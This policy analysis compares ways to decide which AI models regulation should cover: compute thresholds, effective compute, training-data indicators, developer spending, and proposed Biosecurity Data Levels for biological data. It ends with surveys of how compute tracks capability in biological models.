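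Heim and Koessler also rate each of the simpler indicators on the assumption that everything else stays the same. Their "low" rating for the correlation between architecture and risk, for example, compares models trained with equal compute. This comparison suits an indicator meant to supplement compute, which has to find differences in risk among models trained with similar amounts of it. For that purpose, the "medium" for data is quite encouraging and the "low" for architecture and training is discouraging. But the comparison is unsuitable for judging a replacement for compute, because actual models differ in compute by factors of thousands.

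### Reasoning models and the low rating for training methods

The low rating for training methods was soon tested by OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report that o1 performed significantly better than any other leading model, particularly in mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models in the same subjects, and a few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. These models also do better when they have more time to think, but a threshold on training compute doesn't count inference compute, the computing a model does while answering. Google, DeepSeek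 and nearly all other leading developers soon adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning too.

Heim and Koessler had expected less from post-training. They cited estimates that it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought it unlikely to lift a model to the level of others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a lecture by an employee of the model's developer, but the true gain could be far smaller and still exceed the earlier estimates.

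The low rating therefore looks out of date as a statement about capability, at least for mathematics and programming. But a training method that greatly improves models can still be a poor indicator, because it may be of little use for telling them apart. Once every leading developer uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, knowing that a model was trained this way no longer distinguishes it from its rivals, or from the many small models that copy the technique.

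The amount of reinforcement learning would be more informative than its presence alone, and developers can count it in operations. But adding those operations to the total changes little. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite observers who in 2025 put post-training at 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. At 15%, the total is only about 1.2 times the pre-training compute, while the main legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The sum also gives every operation the same weight, although an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for pre-training. To weight them differently, a regulator would need evidence for the weights.

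Measurement also remains difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan suspect that future risks may depend more on particular techniques, such as certain forms of reinforcement learning, than on compute, but they expect lawmakers to find those techniques even harder to define in advance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that governments can track ever-larger pre-training runs and roughly predict what each will produce, but have less warning of progress that comes from other stages of training.

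### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to put improvements in architecture and training on the same scale as compute. It is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a new model's performance:

C_eff = g × C

Here C is the compute the developer used, and g is how many times as much compute the older methods would have needed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and it reaches a loss for which the methods behind GPT-4 would have needed 8 × 10^25. Then g is 4 and the effective compute is 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold on effective compute would keep its meaning as algorithms improved, because g would rise with them.

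The value of g depends on how one measures performance. The same model might have a g of 4 when measured by loss and 50 when measured by a mathematics test, because reinforcement learning helped much more with mathematics. Heim and Koessler note that researchers don't agree on which measure to use, whether to apply it before or after post-training, or which ways of prompting the model to allow. Loss changes smoothly and is hard to manipulate, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Benchmarks are a better guide, but companies can game them. With either measure, nobody knows g until the model exists, and checking it could require a developer to reveal how far its algorithms have advanced.

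For these reasons Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. They think it suits companies, which have the necessary data and can use it to decide when to pause training and test a model. They also call it highly promising and imagine that a standard set of benchmarks could one day make it something like GDP per capita for AI. Regulators already make a crude version of the same adjustment when they lower a compute threshold because algorithms have improved, but the new threshold is the same for every developer, including those with unusually efficient methods.

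### The dispute over compute

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, argues against compute thresholds because compute doesn't determine capability, and capability doesn't determine risk. The primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who was then head of Cohere's research lab.

Cohere points to small models that outperform large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beats Falcon with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because it compares parameters and not compute. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, which at six FLOP per parameter per token comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A published estimate for Falcon is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama 3 still achieved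 better results with less compute, as one would expect when data and methods improve. But both models are well below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison doesn't show that a legal threshold would miss one of the most advanced models.

On the second step, Cohere argues that risk depends on what the training data contains, where people use the model and what the developer did to make it safe. A model trained on toxic text can produce toxic text even if its training used little compute. Compute thresholds were never meant to address most of the present-day harms Cohere mentions, such as bias and misinformation, and Heim and Koessler agree that other rules should deal with those harms. The disagreement is partly about priorities, since Cohere fears that thresholds will draw safety staff away from existing harms and towards hypothetical ones.

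Cohere proposes moving thresholds that cover the models with the highest scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Such a rule would keep up with the field, but it only works on finished models, and it rewards developers for making their models underperform on purpose. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, which avoids both problems. But a dangerous model could then drop out of scope merely because somebody had trained a much bigger one.

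*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that the critics' alternative would hurt the small companies it is supposed to help. If regulators gave up compute and looked directly at dangerous capabilities, every new model would need expensive evaluations, which many startups couldn't afford. With a compute threshold that rises over time, only a handful of large developers would have to run the tests. This is a good argument against replacing compute with evaluations, but a weaker one against adding a second indicator that is cheap to check, such as a question about the training data, as long as that indicator doesn't send too many small developers to the evaluation stage.

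According to Transformer, developers are also very unlikely to hide a large training run by spreading it over many sites, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars while lying to the government, with a good chance of being caught.

### The case for looking at data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that a model's abilities depend on both the model and its data. They suggest that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. They cite a 170-million-parameter model that scored 81.7 on a test of dividing images into objects, while a Google model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. They also cite a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions after being fine-tuned to make better use of retrieved documents. They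 hypothesize that a model has to be large enough to become fluent, but that beyond that point better data helps more than greater size.

The examples support the claim that the right data can make up for a lack of scale on a narrow task. They don't show that any kind of data predicts danger, because none of the tasks is dangerous and the two image models also differ in design. Gupta and colleagues don't propose a data threshold, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as a single data point. They recommend standard documentation of a dataset's contents and origin. Regulators could combine this documentation with a ranking of risky information to get a first estimate of what a model might be able to do.

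Some of what they report makes data harder to use as an indicator. Large models can memorise and reproduce rare items that make up a negligible part of the training data. A rule about what the data *primarily* consist of, like the American biological clause, could therefore miss a small but hazardous portion. Models can also derive things that no single source contains. Gupta and colleagues imagine a system that works out how to build a toy rocket from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks, neither of which would be on any list of hazardous data. A model can also take in new information after training, from a database or from documents its user supplies. A data indicator will presumably work best for information that is rare, specific and hard to work out from other sources.

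### Proxies as a last resort

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, are wary of all technical proxies, including compute, data and benchmark scores. They would prefer rules about how people use AI and with what consequences. A general-purpose model has no single use, so rules for such models can refer to little except technical properties. They argue that the resulting regulation covers a great deal but does little to address any particular harm. A compute threshold might also include a harmless climate model and exclude a misinformation bot trained with little compute.

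The climate model is the easier problem to solve because a rule can add a second condition, as European law does by limiting its compute threshold to general-purpose models. Evasion is more serious. Wang and colleagues give the example of the European Union's legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and still obtained crops with commercially desirable traits. Wang and colleagues say these crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier.

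Indicators based on training methods may be especially easy to avoid. Developers who use less compute to stay below a threshold usually give up some capability, but they may give up very little by switching training methods if another works nearly as well. If a law singled out reinforcement learning, for example, a company could distil a model that had already undergone it.

Wang and colleagues would accept a technical proxy under three conditions: rules about use must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its costs. Biological risk probably meets the first condition, because liability after the event would do little against a pandemic. The second is harder to establish. A pandemic would certainly be severe, but how much a particular kind of model adds to the danger is an empirical question,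 and Wang and colleagues note that anyone trying to make a biological weapon would still need materials and a specialised laboratory.

### Regulating developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the company rather than the model. In their sample wording, the law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that no one has yet devised a better model-based indicator than compute, and that compute is becoming harder to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the production of artificial training data, and learning that continues after a model's release. They also have to decide what to do if a covered model invents a more efficient architecture and the developer uses that architecture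 to train a successor below the compute threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for solving the counting problem. They are meant to make gaming harder and results more consistent between companies and countries, without discouraging developers from reducing risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the counting questions have many possible answers, that each American state might choose different ones, and that companies would take advantage of the differences.

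They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, since developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A spending threshold avoids this problem and also lets a regulator deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. In one of their examples, which applies directly to data indicators, a developer has a powerful model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker one that has it. Either might be fairly safe alone, but using them together could be dangerous. An indicator applied to one model at a time would miss this.

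A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They write that if dangerous models from small developers spread widely, their approach would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the risks it wouldn't cover.

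Biological models already raise that problem. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for 10^24 FLOP, about the scale of ESM3-large, would cost around $700,000, less than a thousandth of the proposed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also excludes task-specific systems. Developer-based regulation is therefore a serious alternative to compute for general-purpose models, but specialised models still need an indicator.

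### How indicators combine

Most of these positions are compatible, because a law can use several indicators at once. An "and" rule, which requires every condition, covers fewer models than an "or" rule, which requires only one. The American biological clause was a sliding rule, which combines the two. It covered a model if its compute was above the high threshold, or if its compute was above the low threshold and its data were mainly biological.

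Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 20 exceed the high compute threshold, 50 were trained mainly on biological data and 2 do both. An "and" rule covers 2 models and an "or" rule covers 68. A sliding rule, which sets a lower compute threshold for biological models, covers 30 if 10 of the other 48 biological models exceed that threshold. An "and" rule is also easier to evade than an "or" rule, because a developer can escape it by failing any one condition rather than having to avoid them all. A developer can avoid a sliding rule's lower threshold by keeping the share of biological data down, which Cohere gives as an example of gaming.

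An "and" rule can also become narrower over time without anyone amending it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To stop it from reaching small developers as chips became cheaper, legislators added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, that threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26 after two years, while better algorithms would make the models below it more capable.

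"Or" rules fail in a different way when one condition is hard to check. To deal with reasoning models, Transformer suggests also covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did, but concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". A regulator would have to test models below the threshold to know which ones have similar capabilities, and the threshold was meant to avoid that testing.

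A second indicator that developers know before training avoids this problem, which makes the sliding rule attractive for biological models. The rule's lower threshold exempts the smallest projects and limits how many models need an evaluation. But that threshold only makes sense if biological models trained with more compute are, at least roughly, more dangerous. If a small model trained on a few especially hazardous datasets is more dangerous than a large one trained on ordinary proteins, the threshold will exempt the more dangerous model.

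## Expert rankings of biological data by hazard

A regulator who wants to catch small but hazardous biological models has to decide which data make a model hazardous. The most detailed attempt is a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels, which researchers in biosecurity, law and AI published in February 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in *Science*, and the workshop paper *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) set out the levels.

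Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the idea to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA safety. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as the development of bioweapons. They supported data controls in general, and the levels are one group's suggested design for them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* incorrectly reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself.

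### The five levels

The levels rank data by how much the data would probably help an AI model acquire a dangerous capability, such as designing a more transmissible form of a pandemic virus. The table describes each level in general terms. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed condition for access |
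|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
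| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and only results that pass a check could leave it. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way. The system would also stop developers from removing the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data, because the model could pass on much of what the data contain.

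Some of this is still aspirational. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments have been shown to work only for uses other than large-scale AI training. They also list a safeguard that would hide the data even from the system's administrators, but say it may be impossible to maintain throughout a research project.

The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote both papers, guessed in a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Bioinfohazards*, that about 99% of biological data would be at BDL-0. Pannu expected the top two levels to affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories, but nobody keeps a comprehensive record of such datasets, and private companies' work is especially hard to see.

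### Organism and function

The American clause of 2023 treated all biological sequence data alike, and its only test of the data was whether they made up most of the training set. The levels depend on which organism the data describe and on whether they are functional data, which link a sequence to what it does. A developer who used 2 × 10^23 operations to train a model on plant genomes would have had to report under the clause, while one who used 10^21 operations to train a model on functional data from a dangerous human virus would not, even though the plant genomes are at BDL-0 and the virus data are at BDL-3 or BDL-4.

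The clause's term "sequence data" may have excluded functional data. If so, the clause applied mostly to data that Bloomfield and colleagues consider harmless and missed the data they consider most hazardous.

Their central assumption is that functional data contribute most to dangerous capabilities. They argue that cells and organisms are so complex and variable that it is hard to predict from a virus's genome alone how easily it will spread or how ill it will make people. A model would therefore need measured examples of those outcomes.

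Bloomfield and colleagues also give evidence against this assumption. Several models predict the fitness of viruses (roughly, how well they function and reproduce) from sequences alone. As an example, they cite a 2025 study in which King and colleagues used genome language models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the framework "would require revision" if models can generalise well enough from large numbers of sequences. Sequences are the most plentiful kind of biological data, so in that case controls on functional data would restrict much less than they appear to.

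The experiments they cite in support of the framework also concern sequences. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out viral data and found that the models did worse on viral tasks. These results support treating viral data differently from other data, which is the step from BDL-0 to BDL-1. The experiments didn't test whether functional data add more than sequences do, so the order of the upper levels rests on the argument about biological complexity.

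Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels a vocabulary and a "set of hypotheses for further empirical validation", and say their examples of data types are preliminary. The paper reports no vote among experts or formal scoring of datasets. It offers reasoned judgement by people who know the field, and some parts of that judgement are better supported than others. Scientists and governments have worried for decades about the traits at the top of the scale in laboratory research on pathogens. That experience helps to identify dangerous traits, but it is little help in determining which data an AI model needs to learn them.

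This is probably enough to justify a regulator asking developers whether they used data from the upper levels, and testing the models of those who did. It is weaker support for exempting other developers, because if sequences alone are enough to produce dangerous capabilities, a model trained without functional data could still be dangerous.

### Data as an early sign of capability

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies study that Biden's order had asked the Department of Defense to commission, had already proposed using data to anticipate risk. It described the availability of good data as a possible "leading indicator" of new AI capabilities. Most of the underlying rules of biology are unknown, so a model has to learn them from examples. A program that plays chess or Go can improve without additional data because its developers know all the rules.

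The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government looks for a certain capability when a certain kind of dataset appears. If scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, for instance, evaluators would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. The strategy would also set thresholds at which a new capability triggers risk assessment and mitigation.

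Data can be necessary for a capability without showing when the capability will arrive. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures from a public database that scientists had been adding to for decades. A new dataset is therefore a reason to start watching for a capability, though the capability may not arrive until much later.

A new capability can also appear without a new kind of dataset to signal it. The committee found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no datasets suitable for training such a tool. Within the year, King and colleagues had designed their bacteriophages using models that relied on sequences, which the committee had named as one of the few kinds of biological data already in good supply. A regulator waiting for a new kind of dataset would have had no warning. Bacteriophages are much simpler than the viruses that cause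 human pandemics, and the committee may still be right that the harder cases depend on data nobody has collected yet.

In its chapter on data, the National Academies committee considers it infeasible to identify in advance which data to remove so that a model loses risky predictions but keeps useful ones. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which the committee considers more likely to hinder research than to improve security. The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues depends on experts being able to make finer distinctions than the committee thinks feasible.

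The objection matters less for an indicator used as a first filter. A developer who removes data needs to know that the model can't acquire the capability another way, but a regulator choosing which models to test needs only a reasonable expectation that models trained on those data are more often dangerous than others.

### Thresholds based on capability

In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) recommends replacing compute thresholds for biological tools with capability thresholds. Rivera compares AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, with RFDiffusion, which designs new proteins. Training AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold in the American clause. Training RFDiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP, about 640 times less, although designing proteins could create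 greater hazards than predicting their structures. Rivera also mentions GEMME, a model with a handful of parameters that ranked tenth of 72 at predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

These examples show that a compute threshold can miss capable biological tools, but not how often. Rivera doesn't measure the capability or hazard of the first two models on a common scale. The clause also might not have covered AlphaFold 3, because it named only sequence data and may not have included three-dimensional structures.

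Rivera proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, work with scientists to define the dangerous capabilities and their thresholds. Few suitable tests exist, and Rivera expects general ones to be difficult to build because biological tools differ so much in their inputs and outputs. Rivera also wants federal funders to review projects that are likely to produce a dangerous model before funding them. The reviewers would have to judge the plan, including its training data, so even a system of capability thresholds would need an indicator that is available before the model can be tested.

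RAND, a research organisation, has developed the if-then approach further. Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in December, link specific hazardous capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds and policy responses. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for the approach among participants in an expert workshop, who also wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators of risk. An if-then rule lets officials agree on a response before they need it, but someone has to be able to tell when the condition has been met. The National Academies would look at both datasets and capabilities, whereas the RAND framework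 starts with capabilities.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes using all of these measures together. Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, recommends a federal framework for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set thresholds for compute and biological capability. A dedicated federal office would oversee biological data and expand access controls on high-risk datasets according to their sensitivity. AI developers would also have to disclose more about the biological data they train on, and any data indicator would depend on that disclosure.

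These proposals agree, but they are not fully independent. Allison Berke is an author of both the workshop paper on the data levels and the RAND framework, and Elizabeth Cameron contributed to both the RAND and Belfer reports. Rivera, writing for an organisation of engineering biologists, is more worried about burdening researchers but also accepts tiered controls on a small amount of highly sensitive data.

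### Open science and outbreaks

The main objection to restricting data is that biologists depend on sharing them. Biological datasets are already small compared with the text available for language models, and the data that could help someone enhance a virus also help researchers develop vaccines and treatments. Rivera adds that restrictions would favour well-funded laboratories, which can produce their own data or get privileged access to other people's.

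Academic careers also reward openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that such committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. It predicts that most would give little credit for a tool released under controlled access, which also costs money to maintain. Scientists who deposit data in a secure environment instead of publishing them could easily get little credit too.

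Pannu replies that controls on data are the way to keep models open. Academic groups routinely publish their models and build on each other's, and trying to restrict the models would disrupt this. Functional data are a better target for controls because producing them takes money, expertise and a laboratory. If hazardous data are hard to obtain, publishing a model trained without them also becomes safer, since fewer people could retrain it for harm.

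Secure sharing might make some research easier. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) gives tiered data sharing as an example of a measure that serves both science and security. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes federal biological data as fragmented and proposes one tiered framework to replace the incompatible agreements that agencies now use. But these benefits depend on funding. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that secure environments with enough computing power for AI will be expensive, and they want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use.

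Outbreaks are a harder case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the same blog, applies the levels to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories were studying how it enters human cells. Much of their data would probably have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. To lift the restrictions in time, an expert panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and the panel might not yet have met.

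The genome itself would have been at BDL-1, so a vaccine designer would have needed only managed access to it. But designing the mRNA vaccines computationally took very little time, and waiting a few weeks for the functional data could have taken longer than the design work. Pannu points out that the designers also relied on years of research into an earlier coronavirus, which had shown them which protein to target. An exception for the virus causing an outbreak wouldn't automatically open the restricted data on related viruses.

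A government could make the exception automatic, for example by leaving data on any newly discovered human virus open until a panel decides otherwise. That would protect the early response but release hazardous data before a vaccine exists. The blog's author, who otherwise admires the proposal, considers this conflict an implementation problem and asks for an exception that doesn't depend on slow deliberation.

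Restrictions also come too late for data that have already been published. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this by limiting their proposal to new data, and the National Academies' finding that high-quality functional data are scarce suggests that much of the most useful material doesn't exist yet. Publication is less of a problem for a risk indicator, because a rule based on a model's training data applies equally to public and secret data. However, public data make it easier for someone else to add a dangerous capability after the developer has truthfully reported the training data.

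### Who would classify the data

Developers currently decide for themselves which biological data to leave out. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers guess and voluntarily exclude viral data.

Bloomfield and colleagues would give the task to an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as recipients of government grants.

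The design responds to complaints about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the research it oversees. Its data-access committees decide who may use human genetic data. They can take months to decide, and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The National Academies describe similar dissatisfaction with a genetic database whose access committee consisted only of federal employees.

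Both the National Academies and Rivera discuss the NIH's All of Us programme as an alternative. It approves users once, after training and an examination, rather than reviewing each request. Rivera thinks a secure national AI resource should copy its access rules. The National Academies are more doubtful, because All of Us doesn't let researchers use its data to train outside models or take a model out of its system. It may therefore be a poor example for datasets whose main purpose is to train AI.

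Even with faster committees, it would still be hard to decide which level a dataset belongs in. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier rules for asking scientists whether it was "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious, a question on which two committees could easily disagree. Yet their own draft defines each restricted level by what data are "reasonably anticipated to enable" an AI system to learn. They recognise the need for more objective criteria and want the board to specify virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two experts could put the same dataset at different levels, and no one has measured how often that would happen.

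### From grading data to grading models

Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels to control access to data, so a regulator would have to adapt them to classify models. Pannu (2025) treated these as separate tasks in testimony to Congress, asking that the White House science office formalise a framework for data controls and that CAISI have the authority to define the "narrow subset of biological AI models" that pose risks to society.

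The simplest adaptation would assign each model the highest level of any data it was trained on. Pannu comes close to this in The Cognitive Revolution, advising developers to share a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data only in a secure way. If a model were trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary protein sequences and 50 million tokens of BDL-3 data, the BDL-3 data would be 0.005% of the total. The highest-level rule would cover this model, but a rule about what the data primarily consist of would not.

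That rule would also catch many harmless models. A general language model was presumably trained on published papers that report some functional results for human viruses, so nearly every chatbot could end up at BDL-3. A minimum quantity would solve this, but nobody knows what the minimum should be. The regulator would also have to grade existing databases, which the proposal does not cover. Otherwise a developer could train a model on hazardous data published years ago, and the model would count as harmless.

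Distillation creates another gap, because a developer could train a new model on the outputs of one trained on BDL-4 data without having access to that data. To close the gap, the rule would have to give those outputs a level too.

The restricted levels also cover only viruses, so a model trained on toxin data would be at BDL-0. The National Academies found that existing tools can design and redesign toxins, though they expected any resulting threat to remain local. Leaving toxins out makes sense for a framework meant to prevent pandemics, but a regulator concerned with smaller attacks would need more categories.

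A January 2026 framework by Carter and Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, grades the tools directly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes the framework's four risk levels, giving a program that predicts how proteins interact as an example of very low risk, and a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data as an example of high risk. Like the data levels, the high-risk example depends on organism and function, but its functional data are used to confirm that the model works. A regulator who looked only at the training data would find the genomes, which are at BDL-1 if the pathogen is a virus, and could miss the evidence that the model's predictions are reliable.

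Grading models one at a time also misses dangerous combinations, like the pair of models in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) treats data as one layer in a stack with models and other components, and argues that new capabilities come from combining the layers. An AI agent could make a model trained entirely on BDL-0 data more dangerous by combining it with other biological tools.

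## Surveys of existing models: how well compute tracks capability and hazard

A compute threshold works as a first filter if the models above it are, as a group, more capable or more hazardous than the models below it. Inventories of existing models can partly test this, because they show how many models a threshold would cover and some also rate what the models can do. Compute has predicted the capability of language models well, although newer training techniques have weakened the link. Nobody has shown that hazard increases with compute in biological models, and several findings suggest that it often doesn't.

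### Biological models and the 10^23 threshold

In 2024 Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biological sequence models. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the US executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations, but more than a dozen others came within a factor of ten. Over the previous six years, the compute used to train such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. On that trend, the successors of those models would have passed the threshold in about a year.

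Growth in compute had already begun to slow during the six years covered by the average. In a later analysis, Epoch AI tracked the largest models in a dataset of 361 biology models. Among protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, growth fell to about 3.7-fold a year after May 2021. Among specialised models such as AlphaFold, it fell to about 2.2-fold a year after May 2022, though the data are too sparse to rule out rates between 1.1 and 7.4. At the central rates, a tenfold increase takes nearly two years for protein language models and nearly three for specialised ones.

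Several more models have nonetheless passed 10^23 FLOP. ESM3-large took about 10^24 FLOP and AlphaFold 3 slightly more than 10^23. Evo 2 was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. It has 40 billion parameters, so 6ND gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With xTrimoPGLM-100B, that makes at least four models above the threshold. There are probably others, because many developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate their models' compute.

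Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) is the most recent inventory and lists 1,196 models released since September 2024. The team started from about 34,000 papers, used language models to select the relevant ones and extract details, and reviewed only the 72 most notable models by hand. They found compute estimates for a small subset, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Biological models have so many architectures that no single formula for estimating compute works for most of them.

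Information about training data was much easier to find. The inventory names training datasets for 1,009 models, or 84% of the total. Heim and Koessler rated compute as easier to measure and verify than data, but they were rating general-purpose models. In biology, outsiders can usually learn which databases a developer used but often can't estimate the compute. However, a developer knows its own compute, and the name of a database doesn't reveal which parts of it the model was trained on.

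These records also give a rough idea of how many models a data-based rule would flag. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, appears in the training data of 38 models, about 4% of those with known datasets. A regulator could plausibly review that many. Most may well be harmless, since sequences without functional data would be only at BDL-1 on the scale Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

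About one in five models in the inventory are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of these build on the ESM-2 family of protein language models. Fine-tuning usually adds little compute, so two models built on the same version of ESM-2 have almost the same total training compute, even if one classifies plant enzymes and the other predicts properties of a virus. A compute threshold would not separate them, but a regulator could distinguish them by their fine-tuning data.

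Few developers test the hazardous models that a threshold misses, which makes missing them matter more. Only 2.3% of the models in the inventory have a reported evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and 3.2% have any documented safeguard. Leading chatbots account for over half of the models with safeguards. Among the other models, only 1.4% (fewer than 20) have one, and about a third of those rely on filtering the training data.

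A year earlier, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) had reported safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Both were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold at that level applies to some of the developers who already take the most precautions.

### Size and ability in biological models

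GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats compute as a strong predictor of what chatbots can do, but calls it an open question how far this holds for biological tools. Useful biological tools vary widely in training compute. RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train, while ESM3-large took about 2,700 times as much. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would include ESM3-large but not RoseTTAFold, which falls below it by a factor of about 270. Yet researchers fine-tuned RoseTTAFold to make RFDiffusion, the small protein-design tool that Rivera considers potentially more hazardous than AlphaFold 3.

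Some evidence suggests that larger models perform better. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperforms the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 on most of the benchmark tasks Epoch AI describes. But its developers trained it on 1.1 billion sequences from environmental samples in addition to a standard protein database, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra data.

The same problem affects most comparisons between models, because developers who can afford more compute usually use part of it to train on more data. Biohub, a research organisation, trained the protein model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. A survey can show that larger models do better, but can't easily separate the effect of the extra parameters from the effect of the extra sequences.

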